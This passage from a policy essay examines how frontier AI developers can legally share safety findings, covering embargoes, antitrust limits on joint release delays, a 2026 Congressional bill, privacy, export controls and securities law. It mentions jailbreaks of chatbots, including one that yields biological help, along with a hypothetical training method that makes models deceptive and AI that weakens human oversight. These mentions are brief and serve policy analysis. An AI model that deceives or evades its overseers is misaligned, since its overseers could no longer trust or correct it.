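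Barnes argues that someone is always probing, so an embargo that ends at the first probe is worthless. That seems right, and Chainguard gained only about six hours for its users. But Lorenc had a better argument, based on how Chainguard found the flaw. On the previous Friday, a researcher told the company that something was coming in PHP. That night, the company found the flaw with its own tools and a frontier AI model, using a basic prompt. If a hint and one evening are enough, an embargo among 100 companies may protect very little once rumours start.

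*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a five-stage process that OpenAI has proposed for future cases. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and test a repair, partly by asking frontier models to find ways around it. They then give a head start to organisations that can protect many others, inform governments, tell a wider group of distributors and operators, and help people install the repair after its release. In the PHP case, the government bodies that received early warnings included the White House's Super Intelligence Force and the federal cybersecurity agency.

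Under this process, maintainers decide whom to tell about a flaw early based on how many others an organisation protects, how long it needs, and whether it can keep a secret. Participants would reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaked, attackers used it, or a delayed repair put users at greater risk. OpenAI has asked for advice on how long embargoes should last. Participants should also agree in advance on what counts as an attack and who can end the embargo, since Chainguard and the PHP Foundation disagreed about both.

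Insiders coordinated well, but many people remained exposed. Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that many websites shut down as a precaution. An analysis cited by Greig found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never be patched.

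### Why a training finding is harder to share

A common type of file hash is 64 characters long and reveals almost nothing about the bank that sends it. The recipient can use it without understanding the attack. A warning about an AI training method may need a description of the method, transcripts and test code, and the recipient may spend days and a lot of computing power checking it. A false warning may needlessly delay a major model, whereas a bank that blocks the wrong website can unblock it in a minute.

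The chipmakers could discuss their flaw because every competitor already knew how processors guess ahead, but an AI developer may be the only one that knows its method works. The FMF's jailbreaks are much more like a bank's indicators. They are short, easy to test and useless for building a better model, so developers could probably exchange them through an automated feed. A training finding stays useful for weeks, so it doesn't have to arrive within minutes, but recipients need people who can explain it and answer questions.

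CISA 2015 may not protect such a finding either, because the act covers information about cybersecurity threats and nobody attacked the model in the Friday example. The Congressional Research Service notes that the act doesn't specifically address AI. Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he wants Congress to update them for threats such as distillation attacks. Lawmakers have also proposed a separate AI law modelled on the act.

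An embargo on a finding about training would also have no obvious leader. PHP's maintainers wrote one fix that every distributor could use, and they had the authority to set the release date. No single group maintains a training method that rival developers have built separately. Each developer would have to design its own fix, perhaps by retraining its model, and one could be ready months before another.

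## Does antitrust law forbid sharing safety findings?

American antitrust law rarely forbids competitors from sharing safety findings, but it probably does forbid them from agreeing to delay the release of their models. A warning about a jailbreak doesn't reveal a company's prices or sales to its rivals. A joint delay limits what customers can buy, and courts usually condemn such limits without asking whether the companies had a good reason. Lawyers are often wary of both, because even a weak lawsuit is expensive and a conversation about safety findings can easily lead to one about delaying releases.

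### How courts judge agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It covers only agreements, so a company that decides alone to hold back a product doesn't violate it.

Courts judge agreements between competitors in two main ways. They treat some, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, as illegal in themselves, or *per se*. The plaintiff then has to prove only that the agreement existed, and the companies can't defend it by pointing to its benefits. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

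Companies can break antitrust law by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price. In *Container Corp.* (1969), cardboard box makers told each other, on request, what they had recently charged particular customers. The Supreme Court held this illegal because a few firms dominated the market and the exchange tended to keep prices level. In *U.S. Gypsum* (1978), the Court added that such exchanges are not automatically illegal, since they can make a market work better. It told judges to look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

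In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an appeals court explained what makes sharing information risky under antitrust law. Oil companies had compared what they paid their staff. The court let the case against them proceed, partly because the data were recent, detailed and unavailable to the employees, and because the companies met to discuss them.

Developers are at a disadvantage because only a few companies train frontier models, but it helps them that a typical safety finding is technical and doesn't help anyone coordinate prices. Federal agencies reasoned the same way about cyber threats in 2014. A jailbreak is recent, detailed and secret, like the information in *Todd*, but secrecy alone can't settle the matter, because customers don't need to know about a jailbreak to get a fair price.

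European law reaches similar results through different rules. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Restrictions by object resemble the American *per se* category, but companies can still seek an exemption by proving that their cooperation is necessary and benefits consumers. European regulators can treat a single exchange of future plans as a violation, and they presume that a company will use the plans it receives from a rival unless it objects. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

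### Five exchanges, from safest to riskiest

The ranking below applies American law as of December 2026 and assumes that the companies are leading developers with no special exemption.

| Exchange | Main legal concern | Risk | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A jailbreak report | Almost none | Very low | Send only the examples and success rates |
| 2. A shared test for a dangerous capability | The test could become a joint rule about what members may sell | Low | Each company decides alone what to do about a failed test |
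| 3. An unreleased model's results, with its launch date | Rivals could time their own launches or set prices around it | Medium | Leave out the date and send the results only to safety staff |
| 4. A joint ban on a customer | Group boycott | High | Share the evidence, then let each company decide |
| 5. An agreement to delay release | Restriction of output | Very high | Each company decides alone, or a law requires the delay |

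The jailbreak report is safest because it helps the recipient repair its product and gives it no reason to compete less.

A shared test should also survive the rule of reason, because it saves each company from building its own and makes the results comparable. But if the companies agree not to sell any model until it passes, they have moved from the second exchange to the fifth, even if the test is the same.

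In the third exchange, the results may be worth sharing, but the launch date is the problem. A developer that knows its rival will launch nothing before March can keep its prices high until then, or take longer over its own model. The results can also reveal how strong the rival's next product is, so sharing them carries some risk even without the date.

A joint ban may break antitrust law even if the customer has violated every company's terms. In 1941, the Supreme Court ruled against dress designers who had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. It held that the designers could not use a boycott to stop the copying, even if the copying was unlawful. A joint ban on companies that distill American models would be worryingly similar, especially since a distiller is also a competitor. Later courts have been less willing to condemn boycotts automatically, but they remain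 suspicious when the companies involved control something others need. The risk is much lower if companies share evidence that an account belongs to someone trying to make a weapon, and each decides for itself to close the account.

### Why a joint delay is different

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure and also the one most likely to break antitrust law. If a court saw the pause as a restriction of output, it would be illegal *per se*. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, compliance checks and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

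The companies might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, since judges have little experience of agreements like this, but they could still lose. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the court would not let an industry argue otherwise. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product, but no court has tested this.

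The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, analyses four versions that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure. This raises little concern because nobody has agreed to anything.
- The developers sign a contract to pause when one of their models fails a test. This carries the greatest risk.
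- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when any model fails. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still takes another company's product off the market.
- A law requires the pause. Obeying it doesn't violate antitrust law.

The third version matters for evaluators such as METR, which works inside more than one developer. If its contracts allow it, an evaluator can probably warn several developers about the same fault without creating an antitrust problem. The contracts would create one if they also required every developer to stop.

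Even cooperation that the government would welcome may count as a joint delay. The White House's June order called for a voluntary 30-day review before release. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, several companies might be willing to give officials more time but fear falling behind if they do so alone. Agreeing with each other to wait would remove that fear, but the agreement would create an antitrust problem.

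In the Friday example, the first developer could lawfully warn its rival, and the rival could lawfully postpone its release, since neither would have promised anything. But if the first developer offered to hold back its own model for as long as the rival did, and the rival accepted, they would have made the fifth exchange. The rival would be wise to record its own reasons for the delay and the date it decided, because a plaintiff who saw a private call followed by two delays would suspect a deal.

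### Why lawyers hesitate over lawful sharing

In the longer paper, Felstead considers it unlikely that sharing incident reports or testing each other's models would raise serious antitrust concerns. Yet Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say in closed meetings that their companies' lawyers are an obstacle to such sharing. Antitrust law depends too much on the facts of each case for a lawyer to give researchers general permission to call a rival developer.

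Companies that misjudge what antitrust law allows can owe large damages. Private plaintiffs, not just the federal government, can sue, and they can recover three times their losses. If 10 million subscribers prove that an illegal agreement made each of their subscriptions worth $5 less, the companies owe them three times the $50 million loss, or $150 million, plus legal fees. The plaintiffs may collect all of it from one company. State attorneys general can also bring cases, and they don't have to follow federal enforcement priorities.

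Lawyers also lost a source of reassurance in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors. The guidelines contained nothing specific to AI companies. Their "safety zones" covered groups with no more than 20% of a market, and joint research with at least three independent competing efforts. The leading AI developers would probably have been too large for the first and might have struggled to meet the second if most of them took part. But the guidelines also explained how officials would analyse a case, which lawyers could cite when they approved a project.

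The agencies are working on a replacement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and several research groups have asked them to address AI safety in it. As of early August 2026, the agencies had issued no guidance on sharing information about AI security risks. In April, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said that his staff monitored cooperation between AI companies but that he was open to "creative solutions" (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). A cautious lawyer would probably give more weight to the monitoring than to that openness.

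A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on whether the department intends to challenge a plan, or the FTC for an advisory opinion. Both often take months, so the rival in the Friday example would have released its model long before an answer came. Neither prevents private plaintiffs from suing.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 offers stronger protection. It requires courts to judge joint research by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the agencies, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, so damages in the subscribers' case would fall from $150 million to $50 million. The act covers exchanges of research information and joint testing of models, so it suits a shared test well.

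But the act's rule-of-reason guarantee covers people "making or performing a contract", and two safety researchers who need to talk at short notice don't have one. FMF members have already signed an agreement, so they may find the act easier to use than companies with no formal relationship. The act also excludes agreements that restrict the sale of a product or divide a market, so it doesn't cover a joint delay.

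It's hard to know how often antitrust law is the reason developers don't share safety findings with each other. A Just Security article defending a bill on the subject calls it a central factor, but its writers had helped develop the proposal behind that bill. Lawyers who reject sharing on antitrust grounds may be helping their companies avoid a harder discussion about trade secrets or embarrassment. Evan Miller, of the law firm V&E, believes existing law leaves more room for sharing than the public debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The FMF's members have exchanged jailbreaks under that law for more than a year.

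### The 2026 bill

On 23 July 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in each chamber of Congress introduced a bill to remove the uncertainty. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would protect cooperation on six risks:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distills, develops or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
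- AI disrupts critical infrastructure in a way that is likely to have a significant effect on security or public health.
- AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, test, contain or shut it down.
- AI improves itself, or helps other AI improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
- AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

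The Friday finding falls under the fourth risk, because the bill specifically mentions deceptive behaviour and applies during training and testing. The bill would therefore fill a gap in CISA 2015, which may not apply when nobody has attacked the model. Poisoned data falls under the sixth risk if the result could be serious enough, because the bill counts backdoors and manipulated data as unauthorised access. Plenty of ordinary safety work would not be covered. For example, a finding that a training method makes chatbots flatter unhappy users would probably get no protection.

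To qualify, companies would have to act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though the bill's definition allows an "insubstantial part" of the action to have another purpose. Describing a dangerous training method to a rival should qualify even if the method is commercially useful. If the engineers then spent an hour discussing how to use it to make models cheaper, that discussion probably would not qualify. Sharing an unreleased model's test results could also qualify, but companies would need a separate safety reason to share its launch date.

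A company that received information would be protected only if it used the information for security and had reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. For example, it might restrict the warning to its safety team and record who read it. The sender's protection doesn't appear to depend on whether the recipient meets these conditions.

The bill treats sharing and delay differently.

| | Sharing information or assistance | Agreeing to delay or limit AI |
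|---|---|---|
| Notice to the government | None | Written notice to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division before the delay starts, describing the risk and the restriction |
| Government approval | None | None |
| Stated exclusions | Price fixing, dividing markets, monopolising, boycotts, exchanging price or cost information | None |
| Time limit | None | None |
| Public access to the notice | No notice to publish | Exempt from public-records requests |

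The bill would change the law on sharing only modestly, since it would mostly confirm what courts would probably allow anyway. A company could send an urgent warning without asking anyone. The bill would change the law on delay much more, by permitting agreements that courts might now condemn automatically, with no limit on how long they last and no requirement to tell customers.

The missing exclusions could also matter for the joint ban. Companies could not use the protection for sharing to defend a boycott, but a lawyer could argue that a joint refusal to serve suspected distillers limits the "use" of AI and so qualifies as a delay or limit, provided the companies notify the government first. If Congress doesn't intend that, it should say so in the text.

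The bill has some safeguards against abuse. Companies would have to prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. If they failed, the attorney general could ask a court to stop them. Even if they succeeded, a court could stop them if the government showed that their cooperation was likely to increase the covered risks overall. A joint delay that let a less careful foreign developer take the lead might meet that test.

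Because the company bears the burden of proof, a plaintiff could still sue an honest one, demand its internal emails and force it to prove its motives, perhaps after years of litigation. The bill would reduce the chance of losing a case more than the expense of fighting one. In the earlier model of two developers, *J* would have to fall from $45 million to below $5 million for A to gain from sending a warning that reduced its lead. A company that still expected an expensive lawsuit might not value the bill's protection that highly.

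The bill also can't protect anyone from European regulators. Like other bills in this Congress, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law before then.

### Who needs a waiver?

The argument became much more public on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. He asked the government to mediate their discussions "or at least enable" them (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). He thought some discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law, and OpenAI then confirmed that it was already working with its two rivals on safety.

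Altman's position is reasonable for sharing findings and running joint tests. Amodei had good reason to be more careful because he was proposing that competitors discuss how fast to develop their products. Both men used the word "safety" for these different activities, which made their disagreement look larger than it was.

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, so that subscribers got less for their money. They want triple damages, an order to stop the alleged conduct, and permission to represent other subscribers.

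Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs' complaint uses only press reports and executives' public statements. It presents Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' supportive replies as the acceptance. It also cites the July statement by AI employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, as an early sign of coordination.

This may not be enough, because a 2007 Supreme Court ruling requires plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and rivals can behave alike without one. Praising an essay is very different from promising to postpone a particular model. The subscribers would also have to show that the companies actually slowed down and that this harmed them. Nobody had reported a ruling on any of these points by early December.

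The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes. Their lead lawyer shares the fear that AI could kill everyone, but he thinks private deals between profit-seeking companies would make that more likely.

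The suit is about delay, but it could also discourage sharing. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the talks were legally risky, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead as evidence of intent. They also cite OpenAI's confirmation that it works with rivals on safety. A lawyer who reads the complaint may advise a company not to ask for permission or to tell the public that it shares findings. That would weaken trust in a network whose members already publish very little.

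### Is an exemption a cover for collusion?

Many critics think antitrust law forbids sharing safety findings. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a "ruse". The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the Trump administration was calling the campaign "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

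Past cases support the critics. The dress designers and the engineers both had respectable reasons for agreements that also protected their incomes. A joint delay could likewise protect the incomes of AI companies. It would save them the expense of racing each other and give the company furthest behind time to catch up. Outsiders would struggle to tell such a delay from a real safety measure, especially if the companies notified only the government, and did so in secret.

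Independent antitrust experts seem more worried about action by Congress than about cooperation itself. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI need special protection. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One thought business review letters would suit the problem well, and another asked the agencies to reply promptly. A third warned that officials have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against safety, and that doing so once would invite other industries to seek the same treatment for their own good causes.

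The panel answered a question about slowing development, so its opposition to an exemption is little evidence of how it would view an exemption limited to sharing safety findings. The critics' main objections also concern agreements on the pace of development.

Congress could therefore separate the bill's protection for sharing information and assistance from its protection for joint delays. An earlier draft by the Law Reform Institute, which Felstead's longer paper quotes, protected only the sharing. That version would be easier to defend against the charge of collusion. If Congress also wants to allow joint delays, it could require a public notice, an independent check of the risk and an end date. Alternatively, it could have a regulator order the delay, which would remove the need for an agreement.

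The agencies could state publicly, without any action by Congress, that ordinary safety warnings don't break antitrust law. Private lawsuits would still be possible, but judges and company lawyers would take the statement seriously. The FMF could also request a business review letter for its whole sharing programme, listing the types of finding that members may exchange and the details they must leave out. Months of waiting would matter much less if the answer covered every later warning of the same type.

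## What else does the law require to be kept confidential?

Confidentiality rules restrict parts of most safety warnings but rarely forbid the whole warning. A developer can usually tell a rival that a danger exists and how to test for it. The rules mainly affect details about people, unreleased products and government secrets.

Suppose a developer discovers that a group of users is getting dangerous biological help from several companies' chatbots. Its staff try the group's method on their own unreleased model, and it works there too. An intelligence agency has told them in confidence which foreign organisation it suspects. A complete warning to the other companies would have seven parts. In the table, "bar" means sending that part could break the law, and "caution" means the law allows it but the sender could lose something.

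| Part of the warning | Main rule | Bar or caution? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the method works | Trade secrets, if it reveals how the safeguards work | Caution | A confidentiality agreement signed in advance |
| Account names and payment details | Privacy law | Bar in some cases | Send only what the rival needs to find the group |
| The group's prompts | Privacy law; contracts with customers | Bar in some cases | Rewrite the prompts without personal details |
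| The chatbots' biological answers | Export controls | Possible bar for foreign recipients | Leave them out |
| The result on the unreleased model | Trade secrets; securities law | Caution, plus a bar on trading shares | A confidentiality agreement and a trading ban |
| The agency's suspicion | Classification | Bar | An unclassified version, if the agency provides one |
| The company lawyers' assessment | Legal privilege | Caution | Leave it out |

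### Trade secrets and contracts

US federal law and EU law define a trade secret in similar ways. The information must be valuable because it isn't generally known, and the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that emails its test result to a rival without any promise of confidentiality may permanently lose trade secret protection for it. If the rival has signed a nondisclosure agreement, the protection survives. The law therefore doesn't stop a company from sharing its own secrets. Theft is also a danger, and Gekker and colleagues cite a former Google engineer's conviction for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit.

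An ordinary nondisclosure agreement may be too strict for sharing a warning. The agreement used has to let the recipient show the warning to everyone who needs to test or fix its models, and keep the fix after the agreement ends. Ideally, it also lets the recipient warn other affected developers without naming the sender. It must also allow reports to the authorities, because US rules forbid agreements that stop people from telling the securities regulator about possible violations.

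The recipient may also be reluctant to read the warning, because if its engineers learn how the sender's safeguards work and later build something similar, the sender could accuse them of theft. Companies negotiating a merger solve a similar problem with a "clean team", a few people who may read the other side's secrets but don't work on competing products. A clean team could run the biological jailbreak on the rival's model and tell the engineers only what to block. It would be less useful for the Friday finding, because the engineers can't stop using a training method unless someone tells them which one.

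A developer has less freedom to share other people's secrets than its own. The group may have reached the chatbot through a customer's app, and the customer's contract may forbid the developer to disclose anything about how the customer uses the model. Contracts with suppliers may have similar terms. The developer can leave out the customer's name or ask for permission, but asking takes time. A clause in future contracts could let the developer send security warnings without asking first.

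### Accounts and prompts

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls privacy "overwhelmingly not an issue" for the disclosures it discusses, but makes an exception for detailed data on how people use a model. The biological warning contains that kind of data.

The US Stored Communications Act treats the content of messages differently from records about an account. It is unclear whether this 1986 law covers chatbots. If it does, a developer may give a rival the group's account names, but may share their prompts only if the users have consented or the developer needs to protect its own rights or property. Terms of service can ask for that consent in advance. The rules on sharing account names with the government are stricter. Without a court order or similar demand, the developer can usually give officials names or prompts only in an emergency that threatens death or serious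 injury. A group close to producing a pathogen would probably meet that test, but a group asking worrying questions might not.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers names and prompts, and it applies to American companies that serve people in Europe. It allows sharing for a "legitimate interest" if the sharing is necessary and the person's rights don't outweigh that interest. Preventing a biological attack is a very strong interest, but the developer still has to limit what it sends. The GDPR restricts data about criminal offences more tightly, which could make a shared list of suspected terrorists unlawful, but the developer can give those names to the police instead.

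Removing identities takes data outside the GDPR only if the recipient has no reasonable way to work out who the people are. In 2025, the EU's highest court ruled that the same coded data can be personal for the company that holds the key but not for a recipient that can't identify anyone. A developer might send a rival hashed email addresses so that the rival can compute the same hashes and recognise customers they share. The hashes that match would still be personal data for the rival, because they identify people. A developer can remove identities and still warn a rival about a group's method, but the rival can't use that data to find the group.

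Privacy promises can also lead developers to delete evidence. Some business customers want their prompts deleted immediately. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it required 30 days of data retention for its model Claude Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and admitted that this had "real costs" with customers. In the Friday example, an unprepared rival first heard of the problem after 35 days. If it kept prompts for only 30 days, it could no longer check what the group had asked on the day of the discovery.

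### Government secrets and public records

Journalists or competitors may request a warning that a developer has sent to the government, but the federal Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, this exemption has covered information that a company keeps private, at least if the government has promised to keep it private too. The developer should get that promise in writing before sending the warning. California already exempts incident reports from such requests. Under the state's SB 53, officials must also "strongly consider" trade secrets and security risks before passing a report to other authorities (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

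Classification is a firmer obstacle, but it affects only part of the warning. The US government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a developer's finding about its own model isn't normally classified. The main exception is information about nuclear weapons design. The agency's suspicion about the foreign organisation is classified, so an employee with a security clearance who passed it to a rival's uncleared staff could go to prison, however urgent the danger. Only the agency can make the suspicion shareable, by writing a version that omits its sources. If it refuses, the developer has no lawful way to share it.

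Developers also need staff with security clearances to receive such a tip. Gekker and colleagues suggest adapting government background checks for sensitive jobs at AI companies, in some cases without a formal clearance. The same problem could soon affect test results. The June executive order (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026) directed agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to share the results with developers "as appropriate". A company's cleared staff could then learn something about its own model that they aren't allowed to tell most of its engineers.

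At a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants favoured tailoring the level of detail each organisation receives to its clearances and legal duties. Every developer could then receive the general warning, while a few cleared people learned who was behind it.

Export controls can apply even if nothing leaves the country. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The chatbots' biological answers could be controlled if they contain technical information required to produce certain pathogens. A rival's safety team may well include foreign citizens, so the developer should leave the answers out. The rival can learn what it needs by running the method on its own model.

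Sharing the unreleased model itself would be riskier. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that handing over model weights probably counts as a release of technology, but letting someone send prompts probably doesn't, because the user never sees the weights. The export-control agency said much the same about cloud software in 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). But in June 2026, the Commerce Department took the opposite view.

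### The warning that took two models offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Researchers at Amazon found that they could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On Friday, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign citizen, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

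The two sides disagree about whether this was justified. Anthropic complained in a statement that Friday that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said that the administration had first asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the export-control agency later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and didn't need to.

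On 26 June the department dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for approved organisations and for foreign staff at those organisations and at Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

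Keeping quiet would not have protected Anthropic, because another company had found the jailbreak. But any developer that finds a serious jailbreak in its own model now knows how officials might respond to the news. For two weeks the order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have helped fix the problem. A licence agreed in advance for named safety staff would avoid that.

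Regulators can generally use a voluntary warning as evidence against the company that sent it. The June order provides for confidentiality and limits on use when developers give the government early access to a model, but it doesn't forbid agencies to act on what they learn. It also creates no rights enforceable in court. CISA 2015 limits regulators' use of shared cyber threat information, but it may not cover a biological jailbreak. A developer can negotiate limits with one agency, but these may not bind another. Full protection would require a new law.

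A private warning can also contradict what a developer has told the public. California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer warned a rival that its own safeguards had failed but still advertised them as effective, the warning would be evidence against the developer. It can avoid this by correcting the public statement, but the correction may reveal the flaw to attackers before anyone has fixed it.

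An agreed measure of severity might at least make officials' reactions more predictable. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, and how easy it is to use and to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on added ability, while the biological method might score high. Anthropic also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, so the episode did not end its cooperation, although it had little choice because its newest products depended on the Commerce Department's permission.

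### When the developer's shares trade publicly

Securities law has become more relevant to AI developers in 2026. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, listed in June, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Information is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. When an event is uncertain, US courts consider both its probability and its likely size. If the biological jailbreak has a 5% chance of forcing the developer to withdraw a model, and the withdrawal would reduce the company's value by 20%, the expected loss is 1% of that value. Courts don't apply a fixed threshold, but after Fable's 19 days offline, a lawyer would find it hard to argue that such a finding is unimportant.

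American law doesn't require companies to publish every material finding immediately, but they must not mislead investors in the meantime. They normally have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they decide it is material. Anthropic's share prospectus contains 69,800 words about risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*), and mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But such general language might not protect a company that knew of a specific flaw, because courts have allowed lawsuits against companies that described a risk as merely possible after it had happened.

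A rule called Regulation FD stops a listed company from giving material news to market professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, before telling the public. It doesn't generally cover disclosures to officials or rivals. But Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic, as Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes, so a rival that needs a warning from Anthropic may also be a shareholder. The rule exempts disclosures to recipients who expressly agree to keep the news confidential, so the agreement that protects trade secrets can solve this problem too.

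Under insider-trading law, a rival's safety researcher or a government official who receives the warning in confidence may not use it to trade shares, and neither may the sender's own staff. For example, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares when trading began. Anyone who knew of a severe unpublished flaw that morning should not have sold. The usual remedy is to list everyone who receives the warning and ban them from trading until the news is public or no longer matters. The law is a good reason to keep the list short, but it doesn't prevent a company from warning the few people who can fix the flaw.

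### Legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep its confidential conversations with lawyers out of court. If the company shows a rival its lawyers' assessment of the jailbreak, it will usually lose the privilege, and customers who sue later could read the assessment. An exception covers parties with a common legal interest, but many courts won't apply it to companies that share only a commercial interest or a concern about safety. Showing the assessment to a regulator usually waives the privilege as well.

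Privilege protects legal advice but not the underlying facts, so engineers can write a factual warning while lawyers put their advice in a separate document that stays inside the company. The warning may still turn up in a lawsuit. Companies can share cyber threat information under CISA 2015 without waiving privilege, as Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* explains, but no similar law covers safety findings in general.

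### Confidential or embarrassing?

Companies can use all these rules to hide failures. When a company says it can't share something for legal reasons, others can't tell from that statement whether it is protecting a classified source or hiding that it forgot to switch on a safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that developers have legitimate reasons to withhold details of their training data, but warns that policymakers lack information they need about problems that arise during development.

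Some of this secrecy is a choice. SpaceXAI's safety framework says the company "may" give government agencies unredacted information and "may" notify the police of an imminent threat if it decides this is warranted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 25% for sharing with governments and other companies, partly because of that wording. Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected whistleblowers who were contractors or board members, but the final law covers only certain employees. A critic quoted in San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* argued that companies wanted to reduce the risk of bad publicity.

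This kind of concealment is easier to catch if the company has to say which rule restricts which sentence. In the biological example, no confidentiality rule would prevent the developer from telling its rivals on the first day that a certain kind of prompt defeats several chatbots' safeguards, or from giving them a cleaned-up example. A company that withheld even this would be acting out of caution or embarrassment.

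SB 53 already applies a similar test to the safety documents that developers must publish. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but they have to describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the original text for five years. An investigator can later check whether a developer redacted a real secret or hid a mistake. These requirements don't cover private warnings, so a developer that decides not to send one doesn't have to record why.

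## What do outbreak data-sharing networks teach?

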